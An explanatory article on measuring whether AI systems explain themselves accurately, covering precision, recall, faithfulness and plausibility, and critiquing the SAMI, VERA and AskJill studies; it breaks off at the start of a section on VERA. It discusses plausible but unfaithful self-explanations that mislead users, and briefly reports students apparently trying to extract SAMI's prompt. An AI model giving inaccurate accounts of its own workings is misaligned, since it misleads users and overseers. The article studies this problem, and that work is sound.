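# Measuring whether AI systems explain themselves accurately: precision, recall, faithfulness tests and expert review

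## What is a self-explanation, and what would make one good?

A self-explanation is an AI system's own account, in words, of how it works or why it produced a particular output. SAMI, a program that introduces students to one another in large online classes at Georgia Tech, writes such accounts on request. When asked "What is a match?", it answers that a match is a student it recommends to another because they have something in common, which could be location, hobbies, specialisation, classes taken or time zone (Basappa, Tekman and colleagues, 2025, *Self-Explanation in Social AI Agents*).

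Self-explanation belongs to explainable AI, the research that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. Much of that research relies on outside tools, such as a heatmap marking the parts of a photograph that influenced a model's answer. A self-explaining system produces its own explanations. Definitions of "explanation" vary. In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) compared several and combined them into one, which defines an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to someone's understanding of a matter, in some context and for some goal. This definition doesn't require the information to be true, and they propose adding correctness to it.

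People act on these accounts. SAMI has served over 11,000 users, according to the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and users often ask for corrections. In one example, a student in Atlanta mentions being born in Seoul, and SAMI records Seoul as the student's current location. After the student objects, SAMI replies that it traced the error to the step that extracts facts from introduction posts and replaced Seoul with Atlanta. A student who believes this will presumably stop checking. The stakes are higher in medicine. On Substack, harrymayne1 imagines a clinician who prescribes drugs to lower a heart patient's blood pressure slightly because of a model's self-explanation. If the explanation is invalid, the drugs won't change the patient's risk. Accuracy also matters to the people who oversee AI systems, because models now make claims about themselves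 that are "increasingly difficult to verify from behavior alone", according to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026).

### Three kinds of self-explainer

SAMI answers from a written description of the system, called a self-model. Its developers went through the code and wrote the self-model by hand in a format called Task-Method-Knowledge (TMK). Tasks are the system's goals, methods are the sequences of steps that achieve them, and knowledge is the information those steps use. A step can be divided into smaller tasks with their own methods, and so on until the steps need no further breakdown.

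A question then passes through three stages. First, a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage piece by piece) sorts the question by the part of the self-model it concerns, or rejects it as irrelevant to SAMI. Next, a similarity search finds the few stored descriptions closest to the question, a step called retrieval. Finally, the language model writes an answer from those descriptions. If they include a method, the answer goes through its steps in order. Goel, Sikka and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation as Question Answering based on a Task Model*, had earlier built a question-answerer on a TMK model for Skillsync, a system that links companies with colleges to retrain workers. Sushri, Dass and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Cognitive and Generative AI for Self-explanation in Interactive AI Agents*, applied a similar approach to VERA, which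 lets learners build and test models of ecosystems.

No step in this chain examines the matchmaking program while it runs. If a programmer changes the code but forgets to update the document, SAMI will keep describing the old version just as fluently. Basappa and colleagues list having to update the self-model by hand as a limitation of their method.

When someone asks a general-purpose language model whether a loan application looks sound, and then asks why, the model produces the explanation by continuing the text, as it does for any output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) concludes that genuine introspection is unlikely here, because the process that generates the explanation has no access to information about how the prediction came about. The model keeps no record like that of MYCIN, an early 1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, which could list the hand-written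 rules it had actually run to reach a diagnosis. A language model's explanations can still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), the explanations of every model tested helped other models predict how it would behave.

Researchers can also train a model to report on its own internal computation. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) first measured what happens inside a language model, then used the measurements as the right answers in training. The training questions cover what kinds of input activate a particular internal feature, what the model would output if an experimenter overwrote part of its internal state with the state from a different sentence (say, one about Rome instead of Paris), and whether the model's answer would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026)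 notes that a model's general capability can degrade when it learns to describe its internal processing honestly.

The word "self" is used rather loosely here. Li and colleagues hold the model under study fixed and train a copy to explain it, so the explainer is no longer quite the same model, as they acknowledge in a footnote. SAMI's explanations and its matchmaking come from separate pieces of software. Even the language model that explains its own loan advice computes the explanation separately, after it has finished giving the advice.

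### How it works in general, and why it did this

*Adaptable Social AI Agents* (Preston de Miranda, Islam and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes static questions from episodic ones. A question about how the system works in general, such as "What kind of data does SAMI learn from?", is static because the right answer stays the same until somebody changes the system. An episodic question is about one decision, such as "Why was I matched with student x?", and the right answer depends on what the two students wrote and what the program did with it on that occasion.

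SAMI's self-model contains no record of particular matches, so the version that Basappa and colleagues built could answer only general questions. Their test list included "Why am I matched with a particular student?", which sounds like a question about one decision but can be answered with the general rule that SAMI matches people who share characteristics, without reference to any actual pair. The version by Preston de Miranda and colleagues can address particular matches. It searches the database of facts that SAMI extracted from students' posts, finds, for example, the interests that two students share, and has a language model turn the result into a sentence.

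A scorer can use the same answer key for a general question no matter who asks it, but for a question about one decision, the scorer has to establish what happened in that case. A developer can in principle look this up for a matchmaking program. A large language model has no written sequence of steps to consult, so researchers have had to find indirect ways of working out what drove its answer.

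### Five things an explanation can be

Suppose a bank's model takes in forty fields from a loan application and rejects Maria's. Engineers rerun her application with one change at a time and find that the model would approve it if she had a different postcode, or if she had been in her present job for two years instead of fourteen months. No other single change reverses the decision. Maria, who hasn't seen these results, asks why the bank refused her.

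Maria might hear that the model takes in forty fields and returns its result in under a second. This explanation is accurate, meaning that its statements are true of the system. But it is useless as a reply, and she will take it as a brush-off.

Or she might hear that her postcode counted against her, under a rule that the bank's directors wrote. The postcode did count, so the explanation has some faithfulness, which is whether an explanation gives the factors and steps that actually produced the output. But no director wrote any such rule; the model picked it up from old repayment records. The explanation also leaves out the job, and it sounds to Maria like a clerical error. Nor can she do much about it short of moving house. (Faithfulness never comes wholly apart from accuracy, since an explanation that is false from end to end cannot name the real factors. An explanation can, however,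 name a real factor and get everything around it wrong.)

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. Maria would find "You owe too much for what you earn" very plausible, because she has a credit card balance and worries about it. But the explanation is false, so when she pays off the card and applies again, she gets the same refusal.

Completeness is the share of the real reasons that an explanation includes. A printout that listed all forty fields as reasons for the refusal, including her middle initial, would include both real reasons. But it would also include thirty-eight wrong ones, so no reader could believe or use it.

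The last quality is usefulness, which is whether the explanation helps the reader do what she needs to do. Suppose a clerk tells Maria that the computer turns people down in odd-numbered years and that she should come back next year. She knows this is nonsense but comes back anyway, and she gets the loan because by then she has been in her job for over two years.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against judging explanations by how much they help users. They imagine an explainer that highlights the words in a text that supposedly led to a model's answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answers.

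### Two sources of the vocabulary

Jacovi and Goldberg's essay is a main source for the contrast between "faithfulness" and "plausibility", though they did not coin the terms. They complained that researchers often conflated the two or failed to state which one they were measuring. In their example of the harm, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case here, because it makes the judge less wary, whereas an unconvincing one would put the judge on guard. The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* still divides the evaluation of language models' explanations under the same two headings.

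They concluded from the contrast that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. This argument is strong for a large neural network, whose workings nobody can read directly, but weaker for a program like SAMI, whose developers wrote the matching procedure and can compare an answer with the code.

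What should replace human judgement is less clear. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rested on three assumptions, none of which they endorsed outright:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each contributes independently of the rest.

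The assumption about parts of the input leads to a simple test: delete the words an explanation marks as most important and see whether the decision changes. Tests like this are better at exposing unfaithful explanations than at certifying faithful ones, because certifying an explanation would require checking a vast number of inputs. An explanation also simplifies, so it will always fail to match the model on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg called the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for degrees of faithfulness instead, so that a researcher could call a method faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs.

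The other source is a survey by Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They reviewed papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and found 312 that introduced a method for explaining AI models. One in three offered only anecdotal examples as evidence that the method worked, and one in five tested it with users. The survey divides the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, including correctness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth"), descriptions it takes from earlier work. Precision and recall measure much the same two ideas.

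Nauta and colleagues also list plausibility, which they call coherence, and insist on keeping it separate from correctness. A model trained on flawed data will have learned nonsensical connections. A truthful explanation will show them, and a reader may then blame the explanation for a fault in the model. Completeness is also difficult, because the most complete account of a neural network would be all its parameters and mathematical operations, which would help almost nobody. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, describe the same tension between completeness and comprehensibility. They reviewed 105 studies and found no standard, formal or informal, for evaluating systems that explain themselves.

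Basappa and colleagues used both mottoes to score SAMI, but they changed the meaning of "correctness". For Nauta and colleagues, a correct explanation is faithful to the model's behaviour. SAMI's developers counted an answer as correct if they found no incorrect information in it, which is accuracy. The two senses hardly differ for a question such as what data the system uses, but they can differ completely for a question about one decision. For example, the remark to Maria about forty fields would be correct by the developers' standard.

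## How are precision and recall worked out for an explanation?

Precision and recall come from information retrieval, the study of search engines and similar systems. A user enters a query, the system returns some documents, and human experts mark which documents are relevant to the query. The lecture slides for Hacettepe University's *Introduction to Information Retrieval* define precision as the fraction of the returned documents that are relevant, and recall as the fraction of the relevant documents that the system returned:

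Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of relevant documents the system returned, FP (false positives) is the number of irrelevant ones it returned, and FN (false negatives) is the number of relevant ones it missed. In an exercise from the University of Mannheim's *Evaluation in IR* (2020), a system returns six documents, two of them relevant, from a collection with four relevant documents. Its precision is 2/6 and its recall is 2/4.

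Either measure is easy to satisfy alone. A system that returns the whole collection has a recall of 1, for example. F1 combines the two so that this trick fails:

F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. In an example from Stanford NLP's online textbook, one document in 10,000 is relevant and the system returns all 10,000. Recall is then 100% and precision is 0.01%, so their ordinary average is about 50%, but their harmonic mean is 0.02%. For the Mannheim exercise, F1 is 0.4.

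F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but one often matters more than the other. The textbook contrasts web users, who want a first page of relevant results and don't care what else exists, with paralegals, who will read through irrelevant documents to avoid missing a relevant one. A student who casually asks SAMI what a match is probably resembles the web user, while someone checking what personal data SAMI collects is closer to the paralegal.

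### From documents to statements

A search engine returns separate documents, but an explanation is continuous prose, so a scorer has to create the units before counting them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the explanation into statements, the smallest parts that can be marked true or false by themselves.
2. Write the reference list, which is the set of statements that a complete and correct answer should contain. It's best to do this before reading the explanation, which might otherwise influence the list.
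3. Match the explanation's statements against the list.
4. Count. Precision is the share of the explanation's statements that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the explanation contains.

(Researchers also use "precision" in other senses. Basappa and colleagues use it for whether SAMI gives the same answer when asked again, and in some tests it is the share of a reader's predictions about a model that come true.)

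An explanation will seldom use the list's exact words, so matching needs a rule. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) use a language model to do the matching for long factual answers. They tell the model to count a fact as covered if a careful reader who saw only the answer would be confident that the fact was true. Several sentences can establish the fact together, but an answer that is only compatible with the fact doesn't cover it.

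Other matching rules set a numerical threshold. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) evaluates systems that answer research questions by copying passages out of papers, and it measures what share of a copied passage's characters fall inside a reference passage. A copied passage that lies 85% inside the reference passage counts as a match at a threshold of 80% but not at 100%. A scorer who set the threshold after seeing the results could use it to raise or lower the score.

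In document retrieval, each returned document is either relevant or not, so precision and recall have the same numerator. In an explanation, one statement might cover two items on the list, or one item might take two statements to cover. Jafari and colleagues therefore count separately, using the answer's statements for precision and the items on the list for recall.

### Two answers from SAMI

SAMI's developers gave each answer an overall verdict and did not count statements. But they published some answers in full, with their reasons, so precision and recall can be worked out for those answers.

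One question was "What are the different types of responses you are capable of giving?" SAMI replied that it gives individual responses, which recommend matches. It can give three kinds: individual, summary and feedback responses, so the reference list has three items. The answer contains one of them and nothing else, so precision is 1/1, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. The developers judged this answer correct but incomplete. They would presumably have said the same if SAMI had named two of the three kinds, but recall would have risen to 2/3.

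This count leaves out SAMI's explanation that it bases its recommendations on details from the student's introduction post, such as location and hobbies. That is true, but it doesn't describe a kind of response. A scorer who counted it as one more statement would get a precision of 1/2, even though everything in the answer was true.

The other question was "What are your limitations?" SAMI correctly answered that it can connect only students who have opted in. It also answered, incorrectly, that it is limited to students in one of the five specialisations of Georgia Tech's computer science master's programme. The developers called the answer partially correct, and complete because it left out nothing relevant. If they are right, the reference list has only one item, the opt-in rule, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/1 and F1 is about 0.67.

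SAMI had said that students must opt in, and that they do so by putting the tag #connectme in their introduction post. Suppose a second scorer counts these as two statements, both in the answer and on the list. The answer now has two true statements and one false one, so its precision is 2/3. Recall is still 1, and F1 rises to 0.8, although the answer is the same. If the scorer had split the false statement in two instead, precision would have dropped to 1/3.

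Two teams can therefore compare their scores only if they split answers in the same way. Jafari and colleagues also use a language model to split answers, with instructions to break up compound statements and avoid repetition. They extract the reference facts in much the same way. This makes the splitting more uniform, though the model can still make mistakes.

### Scoring the passages or the answer

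SAMI and VERA retrieve descriptions from a self-model before a language model writes the answer, so a developer can score either the retrieved passages or the finished answer. The two scores can be quite different.

Sushri and colleagues show both stages for one question to VERA, "How can I best utilise the output of the system in VERA?" The search returned descriptions of VERA's explanation module, the ecology model, the "what if" experiment and the user. The explanation module came first, although it has little to do with using the results of a simulation. The four similarity scores ranged only from 63.24% to 65.16%. The language model then wrote an answer about analysing simulations and trying out "what if" scenarios, without mentioning the explanation module. If the other three descriptions count as relevant, the passages have a precision of 3/4, but the irrelevant one didn't make the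 answer worse.

The language model can also omit or garble a passage that the search correctly found. SAMI's recall of 1/3 on the question about response types could have any of three causes. The self-model may not describe summary and feedback responses, the search may have missed the descriptions, or the language model may have left them out. Each fault needs a different fix, and scoring the retrieved passages as well as the explanation would narrow down the cause.

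Passage scores are also limited when the search always returns the same number of results. VERA's search was set to return four. If six descriptions in the self-model are relevant to a question, even a perfect search finds only four of them, so recall cannot exceed 4/6. If only two are relevant, the other two results must be irrelevant, so precision cannot exceed 2/4. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* gives a similar example, in which a perfect system that returns 20 documents has a precision of 0.4 because only eight relevant documents exist. It warns against averaging such scores over many queries, because they depend heavily on how many relevant documents each query has.

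One remedy is R-precision, which scores only the top R results, where R is the number of relevant documents. If six descriptions are relevant, the scorer checks the top six results. A perfect search then scores 1 on every question, and precision and recall are always equal. This works in a test, where somebody has already marked the relevant descriptions, but that number isn't known when a system answers a new question. In SAMI, a language model chooses the number of passages for each question, which should help if it chooses well.

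These limits don't carry over directly to the finished answer. One description can contain several of the statements on the reference list, so four passages may be enough for a complete answer. On the other hand, the answer may have a limit that the passages don't. VERA's prompt asked the language model to aim for one or two sentences, which would leave little room for a reference list of ten statements. (The model didn't always obey. Its answer to the question above was four sentences long.)

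### Deciding what a complete answer contains

SAMI's developers could judge completeness because they knew the system. For a long answer on an open topic, nobody has a ready-made list of what the answer should include, so researchers have tried several ways of deciding what to measure recall against.

The simplest way to work out recall is to pick a target number of statements. In the formula in *FactCorrector* (2026), the scorer chooses a target K, counts the statements that an outside source supports, and divides that count by K, with a maximum score of 1. It doesn't matter which statements they are. With a target of three, SAMI's answer about response types would get full recall because it correctly mentions individual responses, location and hobbies, even though it leaves out two of the three kinds of response.

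Jafari and colleagues object to the way earlier work chose the number, which was to take the median number of statements that a group of models produced. The target then depends on the models under test. They build a list of facts from outside sources instead:

1. A search retrieves documents relevant to the question, from Wikipedia or Google for example.
2. A language model extracts short factual statements from each passage, and a clustering step removes near-duplicates.
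3. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps to answer the question) and again from 1 to 5 for salience (how central it is to the topic).
4. The method rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1, adds them with adjustable weights to get the fact's importance, and ranks the facts. The reference list is either a fixed number of facts from the top of the ranking or every fact above some threshold.

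Recall is then the share of these facts that the answer covers. A weighted version divides the total importance of the covered facts by that of the whole list. Suppose a judge gave "individual responses" the top rating on both scales, and gave summary and feedback responses a 2 on both. With equal weights, the three importance scores would be 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and SAMI's recall would rise from 1/3 to 2/3. The higher score is sensible if students rarely see the other two kinds of response, but it depends on the judge's opinion of what matters.

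This method defines precision slightly differently, as the share of the answer's statements that the retrieved documents support, whether or not those statements are on the list. Jafari and colleagues tried the method on six models, all now old, including GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3.1. On biographies, the best precision was 14.1% and the best recall was 10.9%. That precision is very low, but most of the failed statements were only unsupported, and far fewer contradicted the documents. Some of the unsupported statements may well have been true, but the search found no evidence for them.

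They conclude that models do better on precision than on recall. That holds for biographies and for one of the other two sets of questions, but half the models had higher recall than precision on the third set. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, had 38.6% precision and 42.6% recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite clearly showed the trade-off between the two measures on the same set. It wrote about eight statements for every reference fact, and had the highest recall (44.4%) and the lowest precision (28.6%).

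A plain list also can't express order or a choice among equally good items. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, address both problems in GAMUT, a set of 1,813 questions that someone wearing smart glasses might ask about what is in view. A language model drafted the questions and reference facts, and human annotators checked them. Where many answers are acceptable, the scorer checks whether the response mentions a minimum number of them, such as two. Where the answer is a process, the scorer checks each step and, separately, the sequence. The sequence check would be useful for a system like SAMI, which could list every step of its matchmaking in the wrong order and still have perfect recall on a plain list.

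GAMUT also penalises contradictions. A response gets 1 point for each check it meets, half a point for one it partly meets, nothing for one it misses and minus 2 for one it contradicts. The total is divided by the number of checks, with each contradicted check counted twice. A response that meets one check out of three and misses the others scores 1/3. If it contradicted one of the others instead of missing it, it would score −1/4. But a false statement that has no bearing on any check doesn't lower the score, so a score like this can't replace precision. For example, SAMI's mistake about the five specialisations would lower the score only if the list had an item about who can use SAMI.

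Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models tested, at 58.7%. It also drafted the questions and reference facts, which may have given it an advantage even though the annotators revised them.

### Scoring explanations by the phrases they mention

Reference lists can also come from inside a model. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) uses such a list, and Sun (2026) describes the same study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. In the study, a language model reads a claim and two pieces of evidence, decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither, and explains why it is uncertain.

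Before the model writes its explanation, a program examines its attention, the internal weights that link each word to other words, and picks the three pairs of phrases that appear to matter most. A pair might be a phrase in the claim and a phrase in the evidence that contradicts it. The prompt then includes these pairs and an instruction to base the explanation on them. A second version, called steering, also adjusts the model's attention as it writes to focus it on the chosen phrases.

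The three pairs serve as the reference list for two scores:

Span coverage = listed pairs that the explanation mentions / all listed pairs

Span extraneous = unlisted pairs that the explanation mentions / all pairs that it mentions

Span coverage is recall, and span extraneous is 1 minus precision. Sun and colleagues calculated both span measures for three models on 600 cases from each of two collections, HealthVer (health claims) and DRUID (closer to everyday fact-checking).

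The scores were low even though the models were given the list. Of the three models, Qwen2.5-14B had the best coverage, 0.44 on HealthVer with steering, but 53% of the pairs in those explanations were extraneous, meaning they were not on the list. On DRUID, only 20% of the same model's pairs were extraneous, but its coverage was 0.28. OLMo-2, the weakest model, had coverage as low as 0.08. Steering raised coverage for every model on both collections and reduced extraneous pairs in five of the six cases. In a separate run on HealthVer, a model trained to reason at length reached a coverage of 0.67 with steering, but 64% of the pairs it mentioned were extraneous.

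The prompt supplies the list, so these scores partly measure how well a model follows instructions, which Sun suggests is why Qwen leads. The list was also imperfect. When the researchers checked 150 pairs by hand, 35 contained an incomplete or vague phrase, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D".

Twelve participants recruited online then ranked Qwen's explanations of 40 claims. For each claim, they saw three explanations in random order under neutral labels: one from an ordinary prompt without the phrase pairs, and one from each version of the method. Two of the ranking criteria were similar to the automatic scores. "Coverage" meant including all the important information, and "non-redundancy" meant avoiding irrelevant or repeated material. The table compares the two versions of the method by average rank, where lower is better.

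| Collection and version | Recall (span coverage) | Precision (1 − span extraneous) | Average rank for coverage | Average rank for non-redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRUID, pairs in prompt | 0.20 | 0.62 | 1.75 | 1.98 |
| DRUID, with steering | 0.28 | 0.80 | 1.62 | 1.68 |
| HealthVer, pairs in prompt | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 1.83 |
| HealthVer, with steering | 0.44 | 0.47 | 1.90 | 1.98 |

People preferred the version with the better scores on DRUID, but the version with the worse scores on HealthVer. This reversal shows little, because the participants barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement, they scored at most 0.03 on HealthVer for every criterion. They also judged coverage by what they thought was important in the claim and the evidence, and had no reason to focus on the program's three pairs.

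Sun and colleagues also report that participants ranked one of the method's two versions first 67% to 78% of the time, depending on the criterion. That is not a strong preference, because two of the three explanations came from the method, and someone choosing at random would put one of them first about 67% of the time.

### Counts and ratings

Counting statements takes work, and many evaluations skip it. VERA's developers rated the recall and precision of each answer as High, Medium or Low. This is quicker and doesn't require a reference list. A rater can also give more weight to important omissions, which a plain count doesn't do.

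But the ratings lose information. High recall means that an answer captures most of the relevant information, so an answer with seven of ten statements could get the same rating as one with all ten. SAMI's answer about response types, which had a recall of 1/3, could be rated Medium (some relevant information missing) or Low (significant gaps), depending on the rater. Medium precision covers both irrelevant material and minor inaccuracies, so a harmless digression and a small falsehood can get the same rating. The VERA developer who rated the answers wrote down a reason for each rating, so other people can see the thinking behind it, but they would still have to guess how many missing statements lower a rating from High to Medium.

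## What did the SAMI and VERA studies measure and find?

SAMI and VERA come from the same laboratory at Georgia Tech and answer questions about themselves in nearly the same way. Basappa and colleagues put 66 questions to SAMI, and Sushri and colleagues later adapted them for VERA. SAMI's developers judged 74% of its answers correct, while VERA's developer rated every answer High for accuracy. The two studies used different rating scales, so these results don't show that VERA is more accurate than SAMI.

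### AskJill, the forerunner

Goel and colleagues had tried a simpler version of the idea with AskJill, the question-answering system they built into Skillsync. AskJill's self-model covered only 10 tasks and the definitions of 41 terms. It left out methods, so AskJill could explain what a training proposal was for but not how Skillsync matched courses to jobs.

To find out what people would ask, the team ran five focus groups with 15 potential users, who raised 52 questions during demonstrations of Skillsync. The researchers turned common patterns into templates, such as "What is the goal of {object}?", and filled them in to produce training questions. They trained a classifier on these questions to recognise what kind of question a user was asking, and AskJill then looked up the matching text in a database. This left little chance of invented answers, but AskJill could still fail to address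 the question. When a user asked why they should complete a training request, its answer was effectively a definition of a training request.

AskJill answered all 1,511 of its training questions correctly, which shows only that it had learned them. Seven users then asked 219 questions on the live site, and it answered 200 correctly (91%). Of the 19 questions it failed, ten were outside its subject (one was about the weather), eight used names that had disappeared from Skillsync's interface, and one contained a serious language error. The later studies of SAMI and VERA didn't combine questions chosen by real users with answers checked by researchers, as this test did.

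### How SAMI and VERA produce an answer

VERA's developers built its TMK model by hand, as SAMI's did, but they worked from software documentation instead of code. Each method in the model is a chain of states, and each step from one state to the next has a subtask or a piece of knowledge as its label. VERA's top-level task is to finish an ecology experiment. It takes a VERA project as input and divides into two subtasks, editing an ecosystem model and finishing a simulation. SAMI's developers wrote its self-model in logical formulas, then translated these into short English descriptions so that a program could compare them with a student's question.

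Both systems then process a question in the same three stages: classification, search and writing. SAMI's classifier has four classes: knowledge, tasks and methods, the whole self-model, and "can't answer". VERA has no separate class for knowledge. At the writing stage, VERA's prompt instructs the language model to use only the self-model and to state when the information is missing from it.

One question SAMI's developers wrote themselves was "How do you find matches for students?" The classifier should send it to tasks and methods, and the search should find the matchmaking method. The language model can then generate an explanation that SAMI extracts facts from introduction posts, stores them as a linked network, and looks for students who share some of them.

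Both systems used versions of GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes when classifying questions and writing answers, but it couldn't supply facts about SAMI that the self-model lacks.

### SAMI's 66 answers

Basappa and colleagues took 57 of their questions from two published banks of questions that people ask about AI systems, and wrote nine more. They used some of the published questions unchanged, such as "What is the source of the data?", and adapted others. For example, they turned a general question about whether the system uses a particular feature into four questions about whether SAMI's matchmaking uses location, hobbies, courses taken or specialisation.

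SAMI's developers rated each answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and separately as complete or incomplete. The table shows their ratings for each kind of question.

| Kind of question | Questions | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (what data SAMI uses) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Output (what SAMI produces) | 22 | 14 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| How SAMI works in general | 17 | 14 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
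| Why not (why two students don't match) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Context (such as who is responsible for SAMI) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Questions written for SAMI | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 66 | 49 | 8 | 9 | 49 |

Basappa and colleagues write that 48 answers were complete, but the numbers in their table add up to 49, a difference too small to matter much. It is more informative that 37 answers (56%) were both correct and complete. The other 12 correct answers, such as SAMI's answer about the types of response it can give, left something out.

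The completeness ratings are also odd. If 48 or 49 answers were complete and only 37 of those were fully correct, then 11 or 12 complete answers contained errors. Only eight answers were partially correct, so the developers must have rated at least three incorrect answers as complete. That is hard to reconcile with their definition of completeness as "the whole truth". They were presumably checking whether an answer addressed everything the question raised, even if incorrectly.

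Six of the nine incorrect answers were to questions about output. Basappa and colleagues suggest that this is because the self-model doesn't specify SAMI's output, which varies from student to student. When they asked "What does the output of SAMI mean?", SAMI replied that its self-model didn't specify the output, so it couldn't give a specific answer. The developers marked this incorrect. The answer was unhelpful, but it accurately reported a gap in the self-model, so "incorrect" covers failures to answer as well as false statements, which are much worse for a student.

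The gap can't fully explain the results on output questions, because SAMI answered 14 of the 22 correctly. Still, it answered 27% of them incorrectly, compared with 7% of the other questions (3 of 44), so a test with fewer output questions would have given SAMI a better score. SAMI also did badly on the context questions, perhaps for a similar reason, since a description of tasks, methods and knowledge has no obvious place to say who is responsible for the system.

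### Asking the same question a hundred times

To see how much SAMI's answers to the same question varied, Basappa and colleagues chose ten of the 66 questions at random and asked each one 100 times. This measures repeatability, although they call it a test of precision.

The 1,000 runs produced only 39 distinct answers. Two questions always got the same answer, four got three different answers each, and two got four each. "What is the system's overall logic?" got eight, and a question about what happens when other students opt in to SAMI got nine. The researchers used a text-similarity tool to compare the different answers to each question, found them very similar, and concluded that they differed little or not at all in meaning.

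Their similarity scores are weak evidence for that conclusion. By default, the tool, spaCy, averages numerical representations of the words in each text, so "SAMI uses location" and "SAMI never uses location" would get a very high similarity score. Someone would have to read the 39 answers to find out whether any contradicted each other.

A consistent answer is also not necessarily accurate. One of the two questions that always got the same answer was "What does the output of SAMI mean?", and the developers had marked SAMI's answer to it incorrect in the main test. If SAMI gave that incorrect answer again, it did so all 100 times.

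### Removing the self-model piece by piece

Building a self-model by hand takes a lot of work. To test how much it contributes, Basappa and colleagues ran an ablation study, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what changes. They asked all 66 questions again at six levels, each with less information about SAMI than the last, and measured how similar each answer was to the one SAMI had given with its full self-model.

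| Level | What SAMI could still use | p-value for the change from the level above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The top four of seven layers of tasks and methods, plus knowledge | – |
| 2 | The top two layers, plus knowledge | 0.02 |
| 3 | The top layer, plus knowledge | 0.24 |
| 4 | No self-model, only descriptions of SAMI in the prompts | 0.02 |
| 5 | One sentence describing SAMI's overall task | 0.01 |
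| 6 | Nothing about SAMI | 0.02 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the removal had no real effect. Answers drifted further from the originals as information disappeared, and every step except the one from level 2 to level 3 was statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. (Making five comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. A strict correction would lower the threshold to 0.01, and only the step from level 4 to level 5 would come close to meeting it.)

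The self-model therefore affects what SAMI writes, but the comparison doesn't show whether it makes the answers better. The new answers were compared with SAMI's own earlier answers, 17 of which were not fully correct, so an answer that corrected a mistake would have counted as a decline. Basappa and colleagues also say that the language model alone can give satisfactory answers, but they report no correctness ratings for any of the six levels. Rating the level 6 answers in the same way as the originals would have shown how many of the 49 correct answers depended on the self-model.

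### Two weeks with real students

In spring 2024, Basappa and colleagues made the question-answerer available in two online courses, Knowledge-Based AI and Machine Learning for Trading. Students who had opted in to SAMI and already had their matches could post a question in a forum thread with the tag #SAMIexplain. SAMI posted an answer, then a second message asking whether the answer was clear and whether it had improved the student's understanding of SAMI.

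In the first two weeks, 11 students asked 20 questions. One question got no answer because the student had entered the tag incorrectly. The researchers say that 11 of the other 19 questions were about SAMI and eight were not, but they list 12 and eight, apparently because one follow-up appears in both lists. The unrelated questions included "Please solve the halting problem" (which is impossible) and one about which course modules would make the tastiest sandwich.

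Even the relevant questions had little in common with the 66 in the main test. In three questions, students asked for the contents of "the task, method and goals of the Social AI agent", a phrase that SAMI used in its answers to refer to its self-model. These look like attempts by AI students to see the prompt. In two others, students asked which hobby was most popular among their classmates and who else enjoyed hiking. The self-model has no information about individual students, so SAMI couldn't have answered these from it. None of the listed questions was about why SAMI had matched a student with a particular person. The sample is tiny, but it supports Basappa and colleagues' own warning that the question banks may not represent what users want to know.

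Seven students replied that the answers were clear and had improved their understanding. Two gave no opinion. The tenth asked three questions and said that one answer had "slightly improved" their understanding and that another had not improved it at all.

One student who had asked an unrelated question also said the answer had improved their understanding of SAMI. The researchers take this as a sign that explanations help whether or not the question is relevant. That is possible, since being turned away with an explanation tells a student something about what SAMI can do. But the student may just have been polite, or may have said yes without thinking. The trial mainly shows that most of these students were satisfied, because it didn't test their understanding before and after reading an answer, and the researchers don't report whether the answers were correct.

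### VERA's near-perfect ratings

VERA does a more complicated job than SAMI. A learner draws a model of an ecosystem, showing, for example, which species eat which, and VERA turns it into a simulation. VERA fills in details about the species from the Encyclopedia of Life, an online library of biodiversity. VERA's question-answerer, Ask-TMK, explains how VERA works.

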